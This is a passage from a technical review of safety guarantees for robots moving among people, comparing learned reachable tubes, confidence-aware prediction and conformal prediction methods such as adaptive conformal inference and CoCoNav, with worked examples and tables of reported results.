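An exact tube is a guarantee for any driver who keeps within its control limits, but a learned tube can be wrong even when those limits are right. The network can give a positive value to a place that the driver can reach, and the robot then treats that place as free. Singh, Feng and Bansal (2024), in *Exact Imposition of Safety Boundary Conditions in Neural Reachable Tubes*, note that DeepReach becomes less accurate as systems become more complex. They trace part of the problem to the first term of the training error, which pushes the network's output toward $\ell$ without guaranteeing a match. Their version builds $\ell$ into the value function so that the match is exact.

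*Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) corrects a learned tube using a bound on its error. For instance, if the network's value is never more than 0.2 too high, the robot can avoid every point with a value below 0.2 instead of below zero. A single point with a large error can make this correction very large. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) therefore allows some failures among its test samples and gives a weaker probabilistic guarantee. Nakamura and Bansal report no error bound for their 14-dimensional tube, so their "safety assurances" are best read as estimates. Even an error bound wouldn't protect the robot from a driver who exceeds the assumed limits, because it would only correct the tube for those limits.

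### Newer versions of the check

Recent methods still differ in whether the robot checks its model of people. *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games* (2025) restricts a person's possible actions to those close to a model's predictions. The designer sets how close they must be, and that setting stays the same even if the person stops fitting the model.

Ullrich, Mujirishvili and Graichen (2025), in *Enhancing System Self-Awareness and Trust of AI*, do estimate reliability during the drive. Their predictor, based on the Motion Transformer network, proposes several paths for each nearby car and gives each a confidence score. Each score is relative to the other proposed paths, so one path can score highly even when all of them are wrong, much as a robot can favour one goal on a list that lacks the real one. Their method, TrustMHE, combines a detector for unfamiliar situations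 with moving horizon estimation, which infers a hidden quantity, here the predictor's reliability, from a sliding window of recent measurements. The system can intervene when reliability falls. They report that the method was effective in three simulated scenarios.

Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, measures the harm a wrong restriction does. He builds on *Deception Game*, in which a learned safety policy takes the robot's belief into account. In his simulation, a car meets someone crossing the road, who may be a pedestrian or a Segway rider and may be heading for any of nine places. The car stops guarding against a type of road user once the probability of that type falls below 20%. This matters because the rider can move at up to 8 metres per second along one axis and the pedestrian at only 2.

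The person in the simulation was an adversary trained to cause failures, and it learned to move in ways that kept the car's belief near uniform. In 1,000 trials, the car stayed safe in 94.3% and completed its task in 99.8%. A filter trained in the same way but without the belief managed 77.7% and 37.6%. In a further 20,000 runs, which started from states that the learned filter rated as safe, Hu recorded whether the person's actions had stayed within the inferred limits:

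| | Runs | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Actions stayed within the limits | 19,525 | 100 (0.5%) |
| Actions went outside the limits | 475 | 338 (71%) |

Wrong restrictions were rare but usually led to failure, while errors in the learned filter caused far fewer failures. Hu therefore trained a classifier to predict from the starting state whether the inference would hold, and let the car use the filter only when the classifier predicted that it would. Unsafe runs fell from 438 to 107 in 20,000, and in 101 of those 107 the inference had failed despite the classifier's prediction. The safety rate certified by conformal prediction, which can turn such counts into a guarantee, rose from 97.34% to 99.21%. This rate applies to encounters with that adversary, and Hu doesn't claim that it covers every possible opponent.

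The classifier makes its prediction at the start of an encounter, whereas $\beta$ changes with what the person has just done. Hu notes that the car can repeat the check as it drives. If the check fails, he suggests handing control to a human driver or to a more conservative filter that ignores the belief. In his simulation, the filter that ignored the belief was less safe than the one that used it, so a fallback needs its own verification before a car can rely on it.

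## Widening predictions from past errors with conformal prediction

The coefficient $\beta$ measures how well a model of people explains someone's latest steps. Conformal prediction doesn't need such a model, because it works with any method of forecasting a person's position. The robot measures how far its past forecasts were off and uses these errors to decide how much floor to avoid around the next forecast.

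### A radius from a list of errors

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, used split conformal prediction, which divides the recorded walks into two sets. The researchers trained a neural network on one set and measured its errors on the other. For $n$ errors and an allowed miss rate $\alpha$, the robot uses the $p$-th smallest error as its radius, where

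$$p = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil .$$

With 99 errors and a miss rate of 10%, $p$ is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 40 centimetres, the robot avoids a circle with a 40-centimetre radius around each forecast position.

If the next error comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked by size, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the radius. This guarantee holds for any distribution of errors, but a poor predictor produces a larger circle.

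To cover a whole run, Lindemann and colleagues use the union bound and divide the allowed risk equally among the time steps. A 5% risk over 20 steps leaves 0.25% per step, so a finite radius requires at least 399 errors. They had 2,000 errors and used the fifth largest as the radius. In a test with three simulated pedestrians, the regions contained the complete walks in 498 of 500 cases, more than the 475 needed to meet the target. In another test, a simulated car crossed an intersection with four pedestrians and violated its safety distance in one of 100 runs.

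The guarantee covers a whole run, whereas the quadcopter's certificate covers single moments. But the guarantee holds only on average over everyone the robot meets. If 95 of every 100 people walk straight across a lobby and five turn off to post a letter, a 95% region can contain everyone who walks straight and miss everyone who posts a letter.

### When people stop behaving as recorded

The guarantee requires that new walks come from the same source as the recorded ones and that the robot not change how people walk. Lindemann and colleagues acknowledge that a robot may change how a pedestrian walks when it gets too close. The robot also calculates the 40-centimetre circle before the run, so the circle stays the same size even if someone turns towards an unexpected door.

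*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) recalculates the radius for each plan the robot considers. The robot first plans as if its forecasts were exact. It then simulates how people would react to that plan, measures its forecasting errors in the simulation and plans again with the resulting radius. It repeats this until the plan and the radius settle or it reaches a limit on the number of rounds. This accounts for the robot's influence on people, but it again requires a model of how they react, and the guarantee depends on real people reacting as the simulated ones do.

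### Adjusting the radius after every hit or miss

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, avoid assuming that the future resembles the past. Their method replaces the fixed miss rate in the formula with a working value $\alpha(t)$ and adjusts it after each observation:

$$\alpha(t+1) = \alpha(t) + \gamma\,\big(\alpha - \mathrm{err}(t)\big) .$$

Here $\mathrm{err}(t)$ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and $\gamma$ is the step size. A miss lowers $\alpha(t)$, which enlarges the next region, while a hit raises $\alpha(t)$ slightly.

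Suppose the robot's 99 past errors are 1, 2, 3, …, 99 centimetres and the target $\alpha$ is 10%. The table shows $\alpha(t)$ and the radius after each observation, with this list of errors held fixed.

| Observation | γ = 0.005 | γ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.00%, 90 cm | 10.0%, 90 cm |
| Hit | 10.05%, 90 cm | 10.5%, 90 cm |
| Miss | 9.60%, 91 cm | 6.0%, 94 cm |
| Miss | 9.15%, 91 cm | 1.5%, 99 cm |
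| Miss | 8.70%, 92 cm | −3.0%, unlimited |
| Hit | 8.75%, 92 cm | −2.5%, unlimited |

At the smaller step size, which Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, three misses in a row add 2 centimetres to the radius. At the larger one, the radius grows by 9 centimetres in two misses and then becomes unlimited, because no past error is large enough. The radius takes seven more hits after the last row to become finite again, and until then the robot has to treat the whole floor as occupied.

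The unlimited region also explains why the long-run guarantee needs no assumption about the person. Once $\alpha(t)$ falls below zero, the region can't miss, so the misses can't pile up indefinitely. Gibbs and Candès prove that after $T$ observations

$$\left| \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{err}(t) - \alpha \right| \leq \frac{\max\{\alpha(1),\, 1-\alpha(1)\} + \gamma}{T\gamma} .$$

In the example, the right-hand side is $181/T$ for the smaller step size and $19/T$ for the larger one. At ten observations per second, the bound guarantees a miss rate within one percentage point of the target after about half an hour with the smaller step size and about three minutes with the larger. A ten-second encounter gives 100 observations, and even with the larger step size, up to 29% of them could be misses without violating the bound.

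This suits daily stock-market volatility, which Gibbs and Candès used to test the method, measuring coverage over two-year windows. It is less suitable for pedestrians. Huang and colleagues object that a robot would need to spend a long time among people before the guarantee meant much. The guarantee also does not ensure that the regions are useful. For example, a predictor that marked the whole floor nine times out of ten and nothing the tenth time would have a miss rate of exactly 10%.

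### From share prices to a flying frisbee

Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, applied the adaptive method to robots. A robot must wait two seconds to check a two-second forecast, so they keep a separate $\alpha(t)$ for each forecast length and update it with the error of the forecast made that long ago. Their system runs ten step sizes at once, from 0.0008 to 0.13, and gives more weight to those that have worked best. It also limits the radius to the largest physically possible error, since agents can move only so far in one time step.

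They simulated a drone dodging a frisbee, with 1,000 throws for each target miss rate. At a target of 2.5%, the drone avoided the frisbee in 99.2% of the runs in which its planner kept finding a path. Smaller regions allow shorter detours, and the frisbee came within 2.9 units of the drone on average, compared with 5.3 for a method based on a Kalman filter, a standard way to track a moving object.

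But the planner found a path at all times in only 83.8% of the runs, compared with 97.1% for the Kalman filter. Dixit and colleagues attribute the failures to sudden jumps in the size of the regions when the step size is too large. Their safety guarantee assumes that the planner always finds a path, so it doesn't cover the other 16% of runs.

### One surprising step

A confidence estimate can react much faster than the adaptive rule. In the earlier example, a single step to the left cut the probability of $\beta = 10$ from 55% to about 0.015%. In the conformal example, one miss enlarges the radius by 1 or 4 centimetres. Bayes' rule takes into account how improbable the step was, while the adaptive rule records only that a miss occurred, so a person 1 centimetre outside the circle has the same effect on $\alpha(t)$ as a person 2 metres outside it.

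The conformal method adapts faster when it adds each new error to its list. If the list holds the latest 30 errors and the target miss rate is 10%, the third largest error sets the radius, so three large errors are enough to enlarge it considerably. But errors in longer-range forecasts take longer to appear. When a person turns, the errors of the two-second forecasts start small and reach their full size two seconds later. By then, at 1 metre per second, she has walked 2 metres in the new direction. By contrast, a drop in $\beta$ widens the forecasts for every future moment at the same time.

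The conformal region has an advantage when past walks already include the unexpected movement. If people often step half a metre aside, those steps are in the list of errors, so the circle is already large enough to cover the next one. The circle can also grow until it contains someone walking purposefully to an unlisted door, whereas even $\beta = 0$ doesn't ensure that the predicted region will contain that person.

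Widening a wrong forecast into a circle wastes space. Suppose the robot expects a person to walk 2 metres straight ahead in two seconds, but she walks 2 metres to the left. The error is 2.8 metres, and a circle of that radius covers 25 square metres, while her full forward reachable set covers only 12.6 square metres. A planner should therefore avoid only the part of the circle that she can reach.

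Li, Guo and Li (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, replace the circle with an ellipse that stretches along the direction in which the forecasts have been wrong. In simulated crowds that moved differently from those in the training data, the ellipses contained people's actual positions 2.6 to 6.1 percentage points more often than adaptive circles, while covering 60% less area. But each ellipse stays centred on the forecast, so if someone keeps drifting to the left of it, the ellipse extends further to the right as well. They also cap each ellipse at about 3 square metres. The proof by Gibbs and Candès relies on regions that can grow until they no longer miss, so it doesn't carry over to capped ones.

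### CoCoNav's calibration

Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoNav*, a paper from August 2026, address both the slow reaction and the planner that runs out of paths. Their system adjusts the radius directly instead of choosing it from a list. For each forecast length, with $q$ as the radius and $k$ counting the rounds, the update is

$$P(k+1) = P(k) + \eta\,\big(\mathrm{err}(k) - \alpha\big), \qquad q(k+1) = P(k+1) + K \tan\!\left( \frac{G(k-1)\,\log(k+1)}{C\,(k+1)} \right) .$$

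$P$ is the proportional part. If $\eta$ is 10 centimetres and $\alpha$ is 10%, a miss adds 9 centimetres to $P$ and a hit subtracts 1. The tangent is the integral part, which depends on $G$, the number of misses so far minus the number the target allows. It stays small while $G$ is small, then rises steeply to infinity. $K$ sets its strength, and $C$ sets the value of $G$ at which it becomes infinite. With $C$ at 1, that value is about 34 surplus misses after 100 rounds.

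The system tracks a single error for the whole crowd, the square root of the sum of everyone's squared errors. This combined error is never smaller than any one person's error, so the guarantee covers each person, but it grows with the size of the crowd. If each forecast is off by 20 centimetres, the combined error is 40 centimetres for four people and 69 for 12, and the planner adds this margin around every person. Using the largest individual error instead, as one version of Lindemann and colleagues' method does, would keep the margin at 20 centimetres and still cover everyone.

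### A planner that checks its own path

Dixit and colleagues' planner has to stay outside every region, so a sudden jump can leave it without a path. CoCoNav first looks for a path with a planner that may enter the regions for a penalty, so a busy room alone doesn't leave it without a solution. A separate program then checks whether the whole path, 12 steps ahead, keeps the required distance from every region. If it doesn't, the program checks a short list of alternatives, such as waiting, slowing down or turning while braking. If none of them passes, the robot brakes anyway and records that it had no certified action. In each planning cycle, the robot executes only the first command and then plans again.

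The guarantee counts these failures openly. Over $T$ rounds, the share in which the robot is too close to someone is at most

$$\alpha + r_T + (\text{share of rounds with a person untracked}) + (\text{share with no certified action}) .$$

The term $r_T$ shrinks to zero slowly, in proportion to $1/\log T$. If $C$ is 1, $r_T$ is about 37 percentage points after 100 rounds and still 16 after 18,000, which is half an hour at ten rounds per second. A smaller $C$ tightens the bound but lets the radius become unlimited sooner. Like the guarantee of Gibbs and Candès, this one applies over long operation and allows several misses in a row during one encounter.

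The last term matters because braking doesn't guarantee safety when someone is walking towards the robot. If 20% of rounds ended without a certified action, the bound would rise by 20 percentage points. Guo and colleagues report collisions and arrivals but not how often this happened, so their tests don't show how strong the bound was in practice.

### CoCoNav in simulated crowds

The crowd tests used a simulated area 10 metres square. The robot moved among 4, 8 or 12 pedestrians, who walked towards it, across its path, or in all directions. Each method had ten trials per setting. The table sums the results across the three kinds of crowd for CoCoNav and for MPPI, the sampling controller that the GPU predictor also used.

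| Pedestrians | CoCoNav reached goal | CoCoNav collided | MPPI reached goal | MPPI collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 of 30 | 0 | 26 of 30 | 2 |
| 8 | 27 of 30 | 1 | 11 of 30 | 4 |
| 12 | 26 of 30 | 1 | 10 of 30 | 20 |

A robot can reach its goal even when the trip was unsafe. With 12 people crossing its path, MPPI collided in all ten trials but still reached the goal in one of them.

Of the other two baselines, ST-Planner, which replans its path as the surroundings change, collided in every trial where the robot moved against or across a stream of eight people. ACP-MPC, the method of Dixit and colleagues, rarely collided but averaged 102 seconds against a stream of eight, compared with 39 for CoCoNav, and never reached the goal within the time limit. Guo and colleagues had to adapt each baseline to their own sensors and controls, which may explain some of the difference.

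These results favour CoCoNav clearly in dense crowds, although ten trials per setting are too few to measure a low collision rate.

Another test compared ways of setting the radius among eight people walking in all directions. The planner with Dixit and colleagues' adaptive method reached the goal in 20% of trials and collided in 10%. With CoCoNav's update, it reached the goal in every trial but collided in 20%. Using only the proportional part of that update gave the same arrival and collision rates, and trips took less than a second longer. The gain over the older method therefore seems to come mainly from a radius that doesn't jump, and the integral part added little.

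Checking each path separately raised the average closest distance from 52 to 56 centimetres and made the trip 2 seconds longer. The planner treats the robot and a person as circles with radii of 35 and 25 centimetres. If the reported distances are measured between centres, the 56-centimetre average is less than the 60 centimetres at which the circles touch.

Guo and colleagues also ran the system on a four-legged robot with a camera and lidar, with all the computing on board. They present this as evidence that the behaviour carries over to a real robot, but they don't report collision rates for these runs. They acknowledge that the calibration assumes the measured positions are correct, so it doesn't account for errors in perception or in the robot's estimate of its own position.

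### Confidence as part of the route

In *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (November 2025), Liang, Luo and colleagues let the planner choose how much confidence to require at each point of its route. For a given place and time, the robot measures the distance to the nearest forecast position and counts how many past forecast errors were smaller. If that distance is 60 centimetres and 95 of 100 past errors were below it, the place gets a confidence of 95%. The planner then weighs a shorter trip against higher confidence.

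A guarantee for each check can mean little for a whole route. If a route has 20 checks at 95% each, their 5% risks add up to 100% under the union bound, which therefore gives no guarantee for the route.

A second planner runs while the robot moves and compares recent errors with the recorded ones. If a statistical test detects a difference, the planner stops relying on the recorded errors and multiplies its safety margin by a factor after each hit or miss. It also requires less confidence for moments further ahead, which keeps distant uncertainty from blocking every path. This is reasonable as long as the robot replans in time. Liang and colleagues demonstrate the second planner with three simulated obstacles. A version without the adaptive regions collided in their example, but they report no collision rates over repeated runs.

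### What each guarantee promises

| Method | Promise | Main conditions | After one surprising step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal (Lindemann and colleagues) | A chosen share of whole runs is safe | New walks resemble the recorded ones; the robot doesn't change them; the planner always finds a path | The radius stays the same |
| Adaptive conformal (Dixit and colleagues) | The average safety rate approaches the target over time | The planner always finds a path | The radius grows if the step was a miss |
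| CoCoNav (Guo and colleagues) | The long-run share of rounds too close to someone stays below a bound | The bound rises with untracked people and uncertified actions | The radius grows if the step was a miss |
| Confidence in a goal model (Fisac and colleagues) | At each moment, a limit on the collision probability | The forecast is calibrated | The forecast can widen sharply |

A long-run error rate doesn't guarantee safety in any one encounter. A robot that meets 100 people a day could get every forecast wrong for one unusual person and still meet its target, because the other 99 walked as expected. The estimate of $\beta$ responds to that person, but it is based only on how well her steps fit the listed goals. If she is heading for an unlisted door behind a known goal, the robot's confidence rises because her steps fit that goal. A list of past errors would at least include those from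 earlier people who had walked on to that door.

Both approaches react only after an error or an odd step. *SPARC* (Hossain, Teusch and Müller, 2026) adds an earlier warning to a conformal forecaster of body movements by measuring how much the observed movement differs from the training data. The 10% of cases rated least familiar had 1.79 times the average error. The researchers give no formal guarantee for this signal and didn't test it with a robot planner.

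Lindemann, Dixit and Guo, each with colleagues, cite the confidence-aware predictor as a method that depends on its model's assumptions, but none of them ran it. No published study appears to compare it with conformal prediction on the same walks. The 48 recorded walks from 2018 would make a useful test, since they include an unseen obstacle and an unlisted goal.

A robot could also combine conformal prediction with estimates of $\beta$, because conformal prediction works with any forecast. It could update $\beta$ after each step a person takes and record how improbable each person's actual position was under the resulting forecast. A high quantile of these scores would set how improbable a place must be before the planner treats it as free. This would correct for a goal model that is regularly overconfident, and a drop in $\beta$ would still widen the forecast when one person did something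 unexpected.
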